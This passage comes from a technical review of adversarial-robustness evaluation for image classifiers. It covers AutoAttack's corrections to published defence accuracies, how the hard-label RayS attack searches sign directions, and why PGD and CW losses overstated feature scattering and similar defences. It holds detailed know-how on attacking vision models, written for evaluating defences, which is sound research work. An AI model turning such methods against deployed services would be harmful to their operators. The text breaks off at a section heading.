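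ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from what remains. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy from 40.8% to 18.2%, or from 52.8% to 26.3% when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues had noticed that Yang and colleagues restarted their attack several times but didn't average the gradient over random draws at each step. AutoAttack does average it, so much of the drop probably comes from correcting a known mistake in testing randomised models.

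### How often each component beat the published figure

Each of the four attacks sometimes did better than the original evaluation on its own. The table shows how often this happened on the 49 deterministic models, and the model on which each attack fell furthest behind the best of the four:

| Attack | Beat the published figure | Accuracy left at its worst | Best attack on the same model | Model |
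|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89.48% | 0.00% | Pang and colleagues' class centres |
| Targeted APGD | 45 of 49 | 32.34% | 20.44% | k-winners-take-all |
| Targeted FAB | 39 of 49 | 79.28% | 20.44% | k-winners-take-all |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 88.55% | 0.01% | Pang and colleagues' ensemble |

Croce and Hein report a worst gap of 70 points for Square Attack in their main text, but including the ensemble from their appendix raises it to 88.5 points.

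Targeted APGD brought accuracy below the published figure on every model except Qin and colleagues' network and three MNIST models. Square Attack did so on all nine MNIST models, so the two attacks together would have corrected 48 of the 49 figures. APGD with cross-entropy went below fewer than half of the published figures, even though it sets its own step size. Many inventors had evidently tested their defences with something stronger than a single 100-step run on cross-entropy.

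### Did PGD and CW fail, or did the testers?

A published figure can be too high because PGD doesn't work on a model or because someone ran it badly. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations, but Croce and Hein's comparison of APGD with six versions of PGD does. For each of the 43 models for l∞ attacks, it includes twelve PGD results, six with cross-entropy and six with the CW loss. The best result for each loss shows what a careful tester without AutoAttack could have found:

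| Model | Published | Best PGD, cross-entropy | Best PGD, CW loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 61.03% | 56.71% | 26.93% |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | 64.25% | 20.23% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Pang and colleagues' class centres | 31.4% | 85.67% | 0.47% | 0.00% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 4.39% | 4.42% | 0.28% |
| Pang and colleagues' ensemble | 30.4% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.00% |

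Of the 13 models with corrections above 10 points, six still looked at least 11 points too robust under the best of all twelve runs. They were the two networks by Wang and Zhang, the k-winners-take-all network, and one network each for feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial training. Even a careful tester using PGD and CW would have missed the vulnerabilities that AutoAttack found in these models.

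On three other defences, the attack failed with the cross-entropy loss but gave nearly the correct robust accuracy with the CW loss. These were Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' network and two versions of the class-centre defence, one with adversarial training and one without. Their inventors could have found the problem by switching the loss, which takes one line of code.

Testing with either loss would have exposed the remaining four defences: Mustafa and colleagues' network, two versions of the ensemble, and a network by Chan and colleagues with a published accuracy of 15.5%. The best run with each loss came within five points of AutoAttack on all four. Their published figures are evidence of careless testing much more than of the limits of PGD.

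On ten of the 43 models, the best PGD run with cross-entropy left accuracy more than 10 points above AutoAttack's figure. Adding the CW runs reduced that to six models. The best of the twelve runs was within five points of AutoAttack on 36 models. PGD with both losses and several step sizes is therefore a good test of most models, but it would have greatly overestimated the robustness of about one in seven of these.

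You can't tell from the size of a correction how well PGD works on a model, either. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of Atzmon and colleagues' network by only about three points, from 43.17% to 40.22%, but PGD with cross-entropy left it at 78.94%, so they must have used a better attack. The correction for the network that Uesato and colleagues trained with unlabelled images was 0.27 points, but it would have been about 4.5 if they had relied on the best of these PGD runs.

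### Which models the study covers

Some researchers didn't answer Croce and Hein's requests, or couldn't supply a model or even code. The study therefore covers only defences that other people could obtain, and it doesn't show how the missing ones would have done. The 13 models with large corrections come from only ten papers, since some papers contributed two. Major conferences had accepted eight of those papers, so peer review hadn't caught their errors.

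Croce and Hein had to retrain three of the 49 models with the inventors' code, including the networks by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues, so they tested copies of these three. The copy of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' network classified 98.86% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 99.42% for the original. Retraining could explain a difference of a few points in robustness, but probably not a drop from 64.25% to zero.

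Some of the published accuracies were also measured on only part of a test set, while Croce and Hein used the whole set except on ImageNet and for ME-Net, where they used 1,000 images. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, chance alone can shift the result by about three points either way, which is as large as many of the small corrections but far smaller than the collapses.

AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds on a model's true accuracy under attack, and for one model they can be compared with a proven lower bound. This MNIST network, designed so that its robustness could be proven mathematically, had a published accuracy of 96.38% under attack. AutoAttack lowered that to 93.96%, and the proofs guarantee at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack's figure is at most 0.64 points too high. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network from the same paper with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24%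 proven. However, networks like these are unusually easy to analyse, and AutoAttack's figure may be less accurate for a model that hides its gradients.

For most of the others, the best available check is whether anyone has since found a stronger attack. In 2026, RobustBench still listed 25 of the 28 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255 or 0.031, with the same AutoAttack accuracies they had reported. It gave a best-known accuracy below the AutoAttack figure for only one, k-winners-take-all. This is weaker than a proof, because few people have a reason to keep attacking a defence that has already lost most of its robust accuracy.

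## How does RayS attack a model using only its predicted labels?

RayS uses only the model's predicted labels, whereas Square Attack, which also needs no gradients, calculates a loss from the class scores. RayS therefore needs many labels to work out how far the original image is from being misclassified. Chen and Gu designed it to improve on three earlier hard-label attacks, OPT, SignOPT and HSJA, which use labels to estimate a gradient.

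### Estimating a gradient from labels

Small changes to a picture rarely flip its label, so an attacker can't use them to measure a slope. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a way around this. Their attack, OPT, picks a direction θ in which to change the picture and measures the distance g(θ) at which the label becomes wrong. This distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, so it has a gradient that OPT can estimate:

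estimate = u · (g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β, with u a random vector and β = 0.005

OPT averages over 20 random vectors to estimate each gradient. Each vector requires a new distance, found by a binary search that can take tens of queries, so a single gradient estimate takes hundreds of queries. On CIFAR-10, OPT used about 41,000 queries per image to reach an average l2 distance of 0.205, and about 134,000 to reach 0.145.

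*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) greatly reduced the queries needed for each random vector, to just one, by checking only whether the distance to the boundary grows or shrinks. It moves the old distance in the new direction and queries the model there. A wrong label means that the boundary is now closer. Sign-OPT combines 200 of these results into one gradient estimate, and it needed five to ten times fewer queries than earlier attacks.

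In each iteration, HSJA, from *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search, queries random points around it to estimate which direction leads toward wrong labels, and takes a step in that direction. The number of random queries grows with the square root of the iteration number, so the fourth estimate uses twice as many as the first.

Even with fewer queries per random vector, the gradient is hard to estimate because it has so many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 gradient has 3,072 entries, and an average of 200 random vectors must lie in the space those vectors span. The best direction in that space captures on average 200/3,072 of the gradient's squared length, or 6.5%, which puts it about 75° away from the true gradient. With OPT's 20 vectors the angle is about 85°, close to the 90° at which the estimate would be useless.

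### The distance along a ray

RayS has the same goal as OPT but doesn't estimate a gradient. It looks for the direction d with the smallest radius g(d), where

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 at which the network mislabels x + r · d/‖d‖₂

Chen and Gu print a slightly different formula which, taken literally, gives a radius at which the label is still correct, such as r = 0. Their explanation makes the intended meaning clear, and Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), whose *GuidedRay* attack builds on RayS, explicitly define the radius as the smallest one that changes the predicted label.

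RayS considers only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1, so all colour values change by the same amount. This suits the l∞ norm because, if the network were linear near the picture, the best attack within an l∞ limit would move every value by the full amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. FGSM does this, and Chen and Gu cite evidence that PGD's solutions mostly have their values at the limit too. A CIFAR-10 picture has 2^3072 of these directions, which is too many to try, but RayS can improve one direction by changing a few signs at a time.

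### Flipping signs in blocks

The search starts with +1 for every value and an infinite best radius. It then repeats these steps:

1. RayS takes the best direction so far and reverses the signs in one block.
2. It makes one query in the new direction, at the best radius so far. Chen and Gu call this the fast check. If the label is correct, RayS drops the direction.
3. If the label is wrong, a binary search between zero and the best radius finds a point where the label changes.
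4. If the new radius is smaller than the best one so far, RayS keeps the new direction.

The first block covers the whole image. Once RayS has tried every block of one size, it cuts the blocks in half and repeats, until each block holds a single value. Large blocks help if neighbouring gradient entries tend to have the same sign, because one flip can then correct many signs.

SignOPT makes the same query as the fast check, but it uses every answer to estimate a gradient. RayS uses the answer only to decide whether to measure the distance to the decision boundary in that direction, and most of the queries it saves come from skipping directions that fail the check.

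Take a picture with four values, all 0.5, and a linear classifier. The correct class leads by 0.8, and changing the four values by δ1 to δ4 makes the lead

0.8 − 3δ1 + δ2 + 2δ3 − 2δ4

RayS tests these directions, with r here standing for the change to each value:

| Block size | Signs tested | Lead of the correct class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | − − − − | 0.8 + 2r | dropped |
| 2 | − − + + | 0.8 + 2r | dropped |
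| 2 | + + − − | 0.8 − 2r | label changes at r = 0.4 |
| 1 | − + − − | 0.8 + 4r | dropped |
| 1 | + − − − | 0.8 − 4r | label changes at r = 0.2 |
| 1 | + − + − | 0.8 | dropped |
| 1 | + − − + | 0.8 − 8r | label changes at r = 0.1 |

The search tests seven directions but runs only three binary searches, and it finds the best of the 16 possible directions. Each sign in the final direction lowers the correct class's lead, so RayS has recovered the signs of the gradient without computing the gradient.

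The code that Chen and Gu released is a safer guide to the binary search than the pseudocode in their paper. The code lowers the upper end of the range when the label at the midpoint is wrong, and raises the lower end when it is correct. The pseudocode swaps these two cases, apparently by mistake. With a boundary at radius 10 and a range from 0 to 55, its search would find a wrong label at 27.5, raise the lower end to 27.5 and keep moving up until it returned about 55. The pseudocode's loop over single values also restarts one value too early, so it never flips the last one.

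The tester sets only the number of queries, since the code fixes the precision of the binary search. RayS makes no random choices, so a second run on the same picture gives the same result. Restarts, which sometimes help PGD succeed after a failed attempt, therefore don't help RayS.

### RayS on a CIFAR-10 picture

A direction with 3,072 entries of +1 or −1 has an l2 length of √3072, or about 55.43. RayS divides the direction by this length, so a radius of r changes each colour value by r/55.43. The limit ε = 0.031 therefore corresponds to a radius of 0.031 × 55.43 ≈ 1.72.

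RayS flips the first block before it makes any query, so the first direction it tests is −1 everywhere. Because the best radius is still infinite, the fast check lowers every pixel value to its minimum, which gives a black picture. If the network doesn't assign the true class to this picture, a binary search starts on the range from 0 to 55.43. Each query halves the range, and the search stops once the range is no wider than 0.001, so this first search takes 16 queries.

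Suppose RayS finds a boundary at a radius of 11.09, where darkening every value by 0.2 changes the label. It next flips the sign of the change for the first half of the values, so the fast check raises those by 0.2 and lowers the rest by 0.2. PyTorch stores all the red values first, then the green and then the blue, so the first half contains the red values and the top half of the green ones. If the network now gives the correct label, RayS has used one query and moves on. If not, a search between 0 and 11.09 takes 14 more queries. Once the best radius is close to 1.72, a search takes 11 queries.

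A tolerance of 0.001 in the radius is far more precise than the attack needs, since it is about 0.000018 per colour value, or roughly 1/200 of one step on the 0–255 scale.

After five halvings, a block contains 96 values, usually three rows of the image in one colour channel, so the blocks are strips, unlike the squares that work well for Square Attack. RayS makes 3,583 flips before it reaches single values and needs another 3,072 to try each one once. Most attacks on undefended networks end long before reaching single values. In Chen and Gu's CIFAR-10 test, the median successful attack took 343.5 queries, too few to reach blocks smaller than 12 values.

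### Rays that cross the boundary more than once

Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, the version of RayS that flips one value at a time ends at a local optimum, a direction whose radius no single flip can reduce. They argue by contradiction that if some flip did give a smaller radius, RayS would find it and would not return the old direction.

RayS may miss the best direction because its fast check can reject a direction that is better than the current best. Suppose the network mislabels the picture along a new ray at radii from 6 to 7, labels it correctly between 7 and 9, and mislabels it again from 9 onwards. If the best radius so far is 8, the fast check queries the picture at radius 8 along the new ray, gets the correct label and drops the direction, even though its true radius is 6.

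Passing the fast check doesn't guarantee that RayS finds the smallest radius that causes an error either. Suppose the best radius so far is 10 and a new direction passes the check. The binary search then queries 5, 7.5 and 8.75. The label is correct at all three, so the search converges to 9 and misses an error at 6.

The theorem therefore needs an extra assumption, for example that each ray crosses the boundary at most once before the current best radius. *Sign-OPT* warns in a footnote that binary search works only in a small local region and that the general case needs a fine-grained search first. OPT does this for its initial direction by moving outwards in small steps until the label changes. Steps shorter than 1 would have caught the error at 6, but searching every ray this way would make RayS much slower.

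Chen and Gu don't report how often rays cross the boundary more than once. The first fast check seems especially vulnerable to repeated crossings, because it pushes every colour value to 0 or 1. If a network labelled such high-contrast patterns as "frog", RayS could fail to find even a starting direction for a picture of a frog, although a moderate change might fool the network.

Even a true local optimum is a weak guarantee, because it only means that a direction is at least as good as its 3,072 neighbours, out of 2^3072 possible directions. The typical successful attack on CIFAR-10 also ends before it starts flipping single values.

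Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, justify the method differently. They argue that RayS gradually approximates the signs of the gradient, as it does in the four-value example, and they found that its direction did become more similar to those signs during attacks on ImageNet networks. Their guarantee weakens with the total error RayS makes in choosing blocks across all block sizes, and such errors may be common. Among the largest 2% of gradient entries, they found that runs with the same sign were on average only about one value long in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. A large block therefore mixes entries with opposite signs, so flipping it improves the match for some entries and worsens it for others.

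These flaws can make RayS miss an adversarial example but not report a false one, because it saves a radius only after the network has mislabelled the picture at that radius.

### Average decision boundary distance

Like FAB, RayS gives a distance for each picture, and Chen and Gu use these distances to define a new measure of robustness, the average decision boundary distance (ADBD):

ADBD = the average, over all test pictures, of the l∞ distance to the nearest decision boundary

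The estimate of average decision boundary distance (ADBD) uses the smallest distance RayS finds for each picture in place of the true distance. On CIFAR-10, this is normally the best radius divided by 55.43. Unlike robust accuracy, ADBD doesn't depend on a choice of ε. It also differs from the average size of successful attacks, which many papers report. That average leaves out every picture the attack failed on, so it can never exceed ε.

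Each distance RayS finds is an upper bound on the true distance. RayS found an error at that distance, but a closer one may exist in a direction it didn't try, in a region the fast check or binary search missed, or in a direction where the values change by different amounts. The average is therefore also an upper bound, so a high ADBD, like a high robust accuracy, may only mean that the attack searched badly.

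A model can also have a higher ADBD than another but a lower robust accuracy, because one picture far from the boundary can offset several fragile ones in the average. If four pictures lie at distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 from one model's boundary, its ADBD is 0.035 and half of the pictures are robust at ε = 0.031. If the distances for another model are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.13, its ADBD is 0.040 but only a quarter of the pictures are robust.

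Measuring ADBD takes more computation than measuring robust accuracy because RayS has to keep searching after it has found an error within ε. Chen and Gu use 40,000 queries per image by default and warn that a lower limit may make the result inaccurate.

### Results on undefended models

Chen and Gu compared the four hard-label attacks on networks with ordinary training. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified pictures per network, with at most 10,000 queries each. The limit ε was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for the two ImageNet networks. Each cell gives the share of pictures that the attack fooled and the average number of queries for those pictures:

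| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Inception V3 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 20.9%, 3,261 | 31.0%, 2,253 | 14.2%, 1,345 | 21.9%, 2,376 |
| SignOPT | 62.8%, 3,784 | 60.1%, 2,601 | 36.0%, 3,104 | 39.9%, 2,625 |
| HSJA | 91.2%, 162 | 99.7%, 1,022 | 19.9%, 750 | 23.7%, 652 |
| RayS | 100.0%, 107 | 99.8%, 793 | 99.8%, 574 | 98.9%, 748 |

On CIFAR-10, HSJA fooled the model on almost as many pictures as RayS but needed more queries. On ImageNet, RayS succeeded on far more pictures than the other three attacks. HSJA has a lower average query count than RayS on Inception V3 only because the average leaves out the pictures on which HSJA failed, which were three quarters of the total and probably the hardest.

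The comparison favours RayS because Chen and Gu built it for the l∞ norm, while the other three were originally l2 attacks. Chen and Gu acknowledge this and attribute SignOPT's weak performance to it. The results therefore show that RayS is a better l∞ attack, but not that estimating gradients from labels is a bad idea in general.

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap on ResNet-50 with newer weights, using the same ε and query budget. RayS fooled the model on 98.8% of the pictures, compared with 22.5% for SignOPT and 12.7% for HSJA. RayS needed 1,244 queries on average, about twice as many as in Chen and Gu's test, so the number it needs depends considerably on the network.

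White-box PGD succeeded on every image in Chen and Gu's four tests. RayS adds nothing to PGD when gradients are available and useful, so its value as a check depends on how well it performs against defended models.

### Newer hard-label attacks

Most of the later l∞ attacks kept the sign flips and tried to use fewer queries. ADBA, for example, flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tries both new directions at the same radius. If only one of them changes the label, that direction is better, and ADBA can choose it without a binary search for either direction's exact radius.

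Comparing two directions requires a radius at which exactly one of them works. If each direction independently works at a given radius with probability a, the chance that exactly one works is 2a(1 − a), which peaks at one half when a = 0.5. A comparison then takes an average of two attempts of two queries each, or four queries. A version called ADBA-md chooses the radius this way and used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison in practice.

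Wang and colleagues compare these four queries with about ten for a binary search in RayS. The overall saving is proportionally smaller, partly because RayS drops many directions after a single query. On six ImageNet networks, ADBA-md needed 42% to 65% as many queries as RayS, with about the same success rate.

DPAttack, the attack that Liu and Zhang's group introduced in 2026, also improves the start. It derives the first direction from the picture's own frequency content, without any queries, and then flips runs of equal signs together so that the blocks follow the pattern of that direction. On ResNet-50, RayS's starting direction needed an average change of 0.518 per value to cause an error, compared with 0.078 for DPAttack's. These are the shares of 200 ImageNet pictures that each attack fooled on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05:

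| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| TtBA (2025, estimates the boundary's orientation) | 0.0% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

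DPAttack has a very large lead at 50 queries, but it disappears by 5,000. The early lead matters to someone attacking a commercial service that charges for each query or blocks suspicious users. A researcher testing their own model can run thousands of queries per picture, so RayS is still competitive among l∞ attacks for that purpose. Yuan and colleagues also found that RayS outperformed HSJA, SignOPT and two newer attacks, Tangent and Bounce, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their own attack, GuidedRay, fooled 56.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures within 5,000 queries at the strict limit of ε = 0.01, compared with 54.1% for RayS.

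RayS is much weaker when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. With 5,000 queries and a looser limit of 0.03, it produced the chosen label for 38.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 81.0% for GuidedRay. On ImageNet, with ε = 0.2, RayS never succeeded, while GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of pictures. Flipping large blocks of an arbitrary starting direction rarely leads to one specific class out of 1,000. GuidedRay starts from a picture of the target class. It makes randomly altered copies of that picture, for example by rotating or cropping it, and uses the signs of each copy's difference from the picture under attack as a candidate direction. It tests each candidate with one query, then uses RayS's block search to refine the first one that produces the chosen label. RayS's weakness matters little in an ordinary robustness test, where any wrong label counts.

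Attacks for the l2 norm have developed separately, and several still estimate gradients as OPT did. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) improves the estimate with gradients from a second network that the attacker can inspect. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses momentum to estimate the gradient at the direction where the search is heading, and reports better query efficiency than 13 other attacks. RayS is poorly suited to l2 tests because it changes every value by the same amount, which produces the largest l2 distance possible for a given l∞ limit.

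## Which defences did RayS expose, and does AutoAttack agree?

RayS exposed weaknesses in three defences that had looked more robust than ordinary adversarial training under PGD and CW: feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial training. AutoAttack confirms these weaknesses and lowers the accuracy of all three defences further than RayS does.

### How the three defences work

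Ordinary adversarial training uses a picture's label to push the picture towards a wrong class. Zhang and Wang objected that this change can give the label away, so that the network learns to read the change instead of the picture. The two researchers, who had already introduced bilateral adversarial training, proposed feature scattering in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019). This method alters a whole batch of pictures together, without using their labels.

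The method uses the network's outputs before the softmax as each picture's features. It then compares every original picture in the batch with every altered one and looks for the cheapest way to match the two sets:

D = the smallest possible sum of T_ij · c_ij, with c_ij = 1 − cosine similarity between the features of original i and altered picture j

T_ij is the amount of original i that the matching assigns to altered picture j. D is an optimal transport distance. The method changes all the pictures in one step of size ε that increases D, then trains the network on the altered pictures with heavily smoothed labels.

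Because D is computed by matching pictures across the batch, large changes to individual pictures' features don't necessarily increase it. Suppose a batch has two pictures, and each altered picture ends up with the features of the other original. The closest matching pairs each altered picture with the other original, so D is zero. To increase D, the alterations must move the features away from those of the original batch as a whole.

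Zhang and Wang tested how much this matching helped by training variants of their network. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy was 70.5% with the full method, 57.5% when they compared each picture only with its own altered version, and 56.0% when they used labels to alter the pictures. They concluded that feature scattering was the main source of the improvement. But PGD and CW overestimate this defence's robustness, so the comparison may only show which variant is hardest for those attacks to fool.

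Adversarial interpolation, by Zhang and Xu, pairs each training picture with a second one. It alters the first picture to move its features towards the second's, and shifts its label away from the second's class. Sensible adversarial training, by Kim and Wang, uses the usual label-guided attack but stops it early. According to Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, the attack stops once the loss passes a threshold, for example when the probability of the correct class drops to 0.7. The network still classifies the picture correctly then, so it is probably trained on few of the strongest adversarial examples.

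### RayS reverses the ranking

Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for each defence, with ε = 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per picture. They included two reference models, a TRADES network and a network that they had trained themselves with ordinary adversarial training. The last column gives the AutoAttack results that Croce and Hein obtained in their own study:

| Defence | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | CW loss, 100 steps | RayS | AutoAttack |
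|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 46.9% | 36.45% |
| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 44.5% | 36.64% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 42.5% | 34.22% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 57.3% | 53.08% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 54.0% | not tested |

The two reference models rank last under PGD but first under RayS. Under RayS, even the weaker of them scores seven points higher than adversarial interpolation, a gap that is probably too large to be explained by which 1,000 pictures were chosen.

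RayS uses only the model's predicted labels, so it should do worse than a white-box attack on a sound model. It does worse on both reference models, by one point and by about three, but it does better than 100-step PGD on the other three defences, by 18 to 28 points.

Chen and Gu also report a 28-point gap for feature scattering, measured against 20-step PGD, which left accuracy at 72.8%. The gap is 26 points against 100-step PGD and only 10 against 100 steps with the CW loss, so a tester who had tried both losses would have found much of the problem. The CW loss helped far less with adversarial interpolation, where RayS still brought accuracy 22 points lower.

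The older hard-label attacks would have been poor substitutes for RayS, because a hard-label attack has to be fairly strong to warn of false robustness. HSJA left adversarial interpolation with 70.5% accuracy, slightly less than PGD did, and Chen and Gu take this as a sign that any hard-label attack might reveal false robustness. But HSJA left sensible adversarial training with 66.6%, more than PGD did, and SignOPT left all five networks with at least 84%.

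### AutoAttack goes lower

The three defences' accuracies are 8 to 10 points lower under AutoAttack than under RayS. Under both attacks, the three score well below TRADES and within a few points of one another. Adversarial interpolation scores slightly higher than feature scattering under RayS and almost the same under AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein didn't test the network Chen and Gu trained, but they tested the original by Mądry and colleagues. It kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, also more than any of the three exposed defences.

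The two studies aren't exactly comparable. Croce and Hein used all 10,000 test images and set ε to 8/255 (about 0.0314) for the three defences, slightly above 0.031. The weights may differ too. Feature scattering had 91.3% accuracy on unaltered images in Chen and Gu's test and 89.98% in Croce and Hein's, although the choice of images could explain that. These differences might account for a few percentage points, but not for a drop from 75% to 36%.

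Ma and colleagues later built an ensemble that replaces AutoAttack's targeted APGD and Square Attack with two attacks of their own. It reduced accuracy to 36.55% for adversarial interpolation, 36.25% for feature scattering and 33.84% for sensible adversarial training, all within half a percentage point of AutoAttack's results.

Feature scattering did much worse on CIFAR-100, where stronger attacks removed almost all of the accuracy it had kept under PGD. Naseer and colleagues trained a network with the method and measured 42.0% accuracy under 100-step PGD, but only 3.0% under untargeted APGD with the DLR loss and 1.1% under their guided attack, which takes directions from a second network.

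### Did the loss functions mislead PGD and CW?

Chen and Gu blame the surrogate losses. PGD is guided by the loss on images that the network still classifies correctly, and an image with a higher loss isn't necessarily closer to being misclassified. RayS compares only distances at which the label has already changed, so a shorter distance is always better.

Two gradient-free attacks provide some good evidence that useless gradients were not the whole problem for PGD on the three exposed defences. Square Attack, which uses the CW loss, came within half a point of 100-step PGD with the same loss. SignHunter, which uses cross-entropy, came within about three points of ordinary PGD. If useless gradients were the whole problem, both attacks should have done much better than PGD.

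Croce and Hein's results for separate attacks allow a further test. Here are the accuracies that each attack left, with RayS for comparison:

| Attack | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation | Sensible adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 64.42% | 71.40% | 56.64% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 66.88% | 61.30% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 48.96% | 49.40% | 48.41% |
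| RayS | 44.5% | 46.9% | 42.5% |
| FAB, untargeted | 40.84% | 40.36% | 38.88% |
| FAB, targeted | 38.48% | 38.99% | 35.41% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 37.29% | 37.54% | 35.93% |

APGD with the targeted DLR loss also follows the gradient of a surrogate loss, yet it beats RayS by 7 to 9 points. So surrogate losses and their gradients can work on these networks when the attack aims at one wrong class at a time. Chen and Gu's explanation fits cross-entropy and the untargeted CW loss, but not surrogate losses in general.

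FAB's results fit their view more easily. Like RayS, FAB looks for a short distance to the decision boundary and has no surrogate loss to maximise. Without a fixed target, it left only 39% to 41% accuracy. But FAB also considers every wrong class at each step, which is another way to avoid the weakness of untargeted losses.

Step size also matters. Chen and Gu's PGD steps were a little under a quarter of ε. When Croce and Hein increased the steps from ε/4 to 2ε, plain PGD with the CW loss lowered accuracy by another 6 to 9 points on these defences. With the DLR loss and steps of 2ε, plain PGD reduced the accuracy of adversarial interpolation to 46.72%, about the same as under RayS.

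Aiming at a wrong class is also not enough if the attack takes short steps. Ma and colleagues ran the MultiTargeted attack, which aims at each wrong class in turn, with steps of ε/10. Adversarial interpolation kept 66.30% accuracy under this attack, but only 37.53% under targeted APGD, which starts with steps of 2ε, in the same study. The attacks' different losses are probably not the main reason for the gap, because accuracy fell to 37.54% under a targeted attack by Ma and colleagues that also starts with steps of 2ε but spends most of its run on the same loss as MultiTargeted.

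### When the two parts of the loss conflict

Ma and colleagues give a more specific explanation of why the CW loss fails here, which they call imbalanced gradients. The loss's gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the strongest wrong class's score and one that lowers the correct class's score. If the two parts point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one, even if the smaller one would lead to an error.

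For example, suppose the input is a single number that the attacker can raise or lower by up to 2, and the correct class's score starts 1 above the rival's. Raising the number lowers the rival's score by 1 per unit. Within 0.1 of the starting point, it also lowers the correct class's score by 3 per unit. Beyond that range, the correct class's score stays constant.

At the start, the CW loss rises by 3 − 1 = 2 per unit as the number increases, so an attack with short steps moves up and gets stuck around 0.1, where the correct class still leads by 0.8. At −2, the rival has gained 2 and the correct class only 0.3, so the rival leads by 0.7. An attack that only raised the rival's score would go straight to −2. An attack with steps of 4, or 2ε, would jump first to the upper limit of 2, where the gradient points down, and then to −2.

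Ma and colleagues found signs of the same conflict in real networks. They ran 20 steps of PGD that raised only the highest score among the wrong classes and ignored the correct class. This attack worked better than the full CW loss on all three exposed defences and on bilateral adversarial training. It worked worse on an ordinary adversarially trained network, as expected from an attack that discards half the loss.

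Their margin decomposition attack builds on this. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it either only raises the highest wrong class's score or only lowers the correct class's score, alternating between restarts. It then switches to the full CW loss. Both stages start with steps of 2ε and gradually shorten them. Without a fixed target, the attack reduced accuracy to 45.07% for adversarial interpolation, 42.16% for feature scattering and 39.91% for sensible adversarial training, each slightly lower than under RayS.

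RayS looks even stronger next to the RayS paper's own CW runs, but those runs seem to have been weak. The paper lists 69.56% robust accuracy for feature scattering under CW, whereas Croce and Hein measured about 56% with 100 steps of size ε/10.

In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues changed only the loss in SPSA, an attack that estimates its direction from the model's outputs rather than its gradients. On 1,000 pictures, replacing the usual loss with their two-stage loss raised the share of successful attacks from 24.8% to 40.3% on adversarial interpolation, from 28.2% to 45.6% on feature scattering and from 37.9% to 48.8% on sensible adversarial training. This supports Chen and Gu's view that the usual losses were misleading.

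Running PGD with 100 random starts of 400 steps each reduced the accuracy of adversarial interpolation only to 70.70%, compared with 72.48% for an ordinary 40-step run. Adding momentum to PGD made the results slightly worse on all three defences.

The causes are less certain. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation both use label smoothing, which tends to give the wrong classes similar scores. When Ma and colleagues added smoothing to ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under their own attack stayed at about 44.6%. PGD overstated robustness by much less here than it did for feature scattering, which also trains with only one attack step per image. For sensible adversarial training, they suspect the fixed probability threshold is the cause but didn't test it separately.

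They also propose measuring this conflict with the gradient imbalance ratio. They take only the colour values where the two parts of the gradient disagree and split them into two groups, according to which part is larger. They then add up the size of the combined gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. A high ratio is a reason for suspicion, but it does not measure false robustness. For example, a MART network had a higher ratio than a network trained with sensible adversarial training, although the MART network was over 11 points more robust under their attack.

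Checking for the usual warning signs of masked gradients didn't reveal any of this. Ma and colleagues ran Athalye and colleagues' tests on the three defences and on bilateral adversarial training, and all four passed.

Ma and colleagues tested whether black-box attacks did better than white-box ones. The three defences passed because the black-box attacks were SPSA and adversarial examples from undefended networks. All three would have failed if the black-box attack had been RayS. Zhang and Wang had been falsely reassured in the same way when feature scattering kept about 80% accuracy or more against adversarial examples computed on other networks.

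### Why RayS is a check and not a replacement

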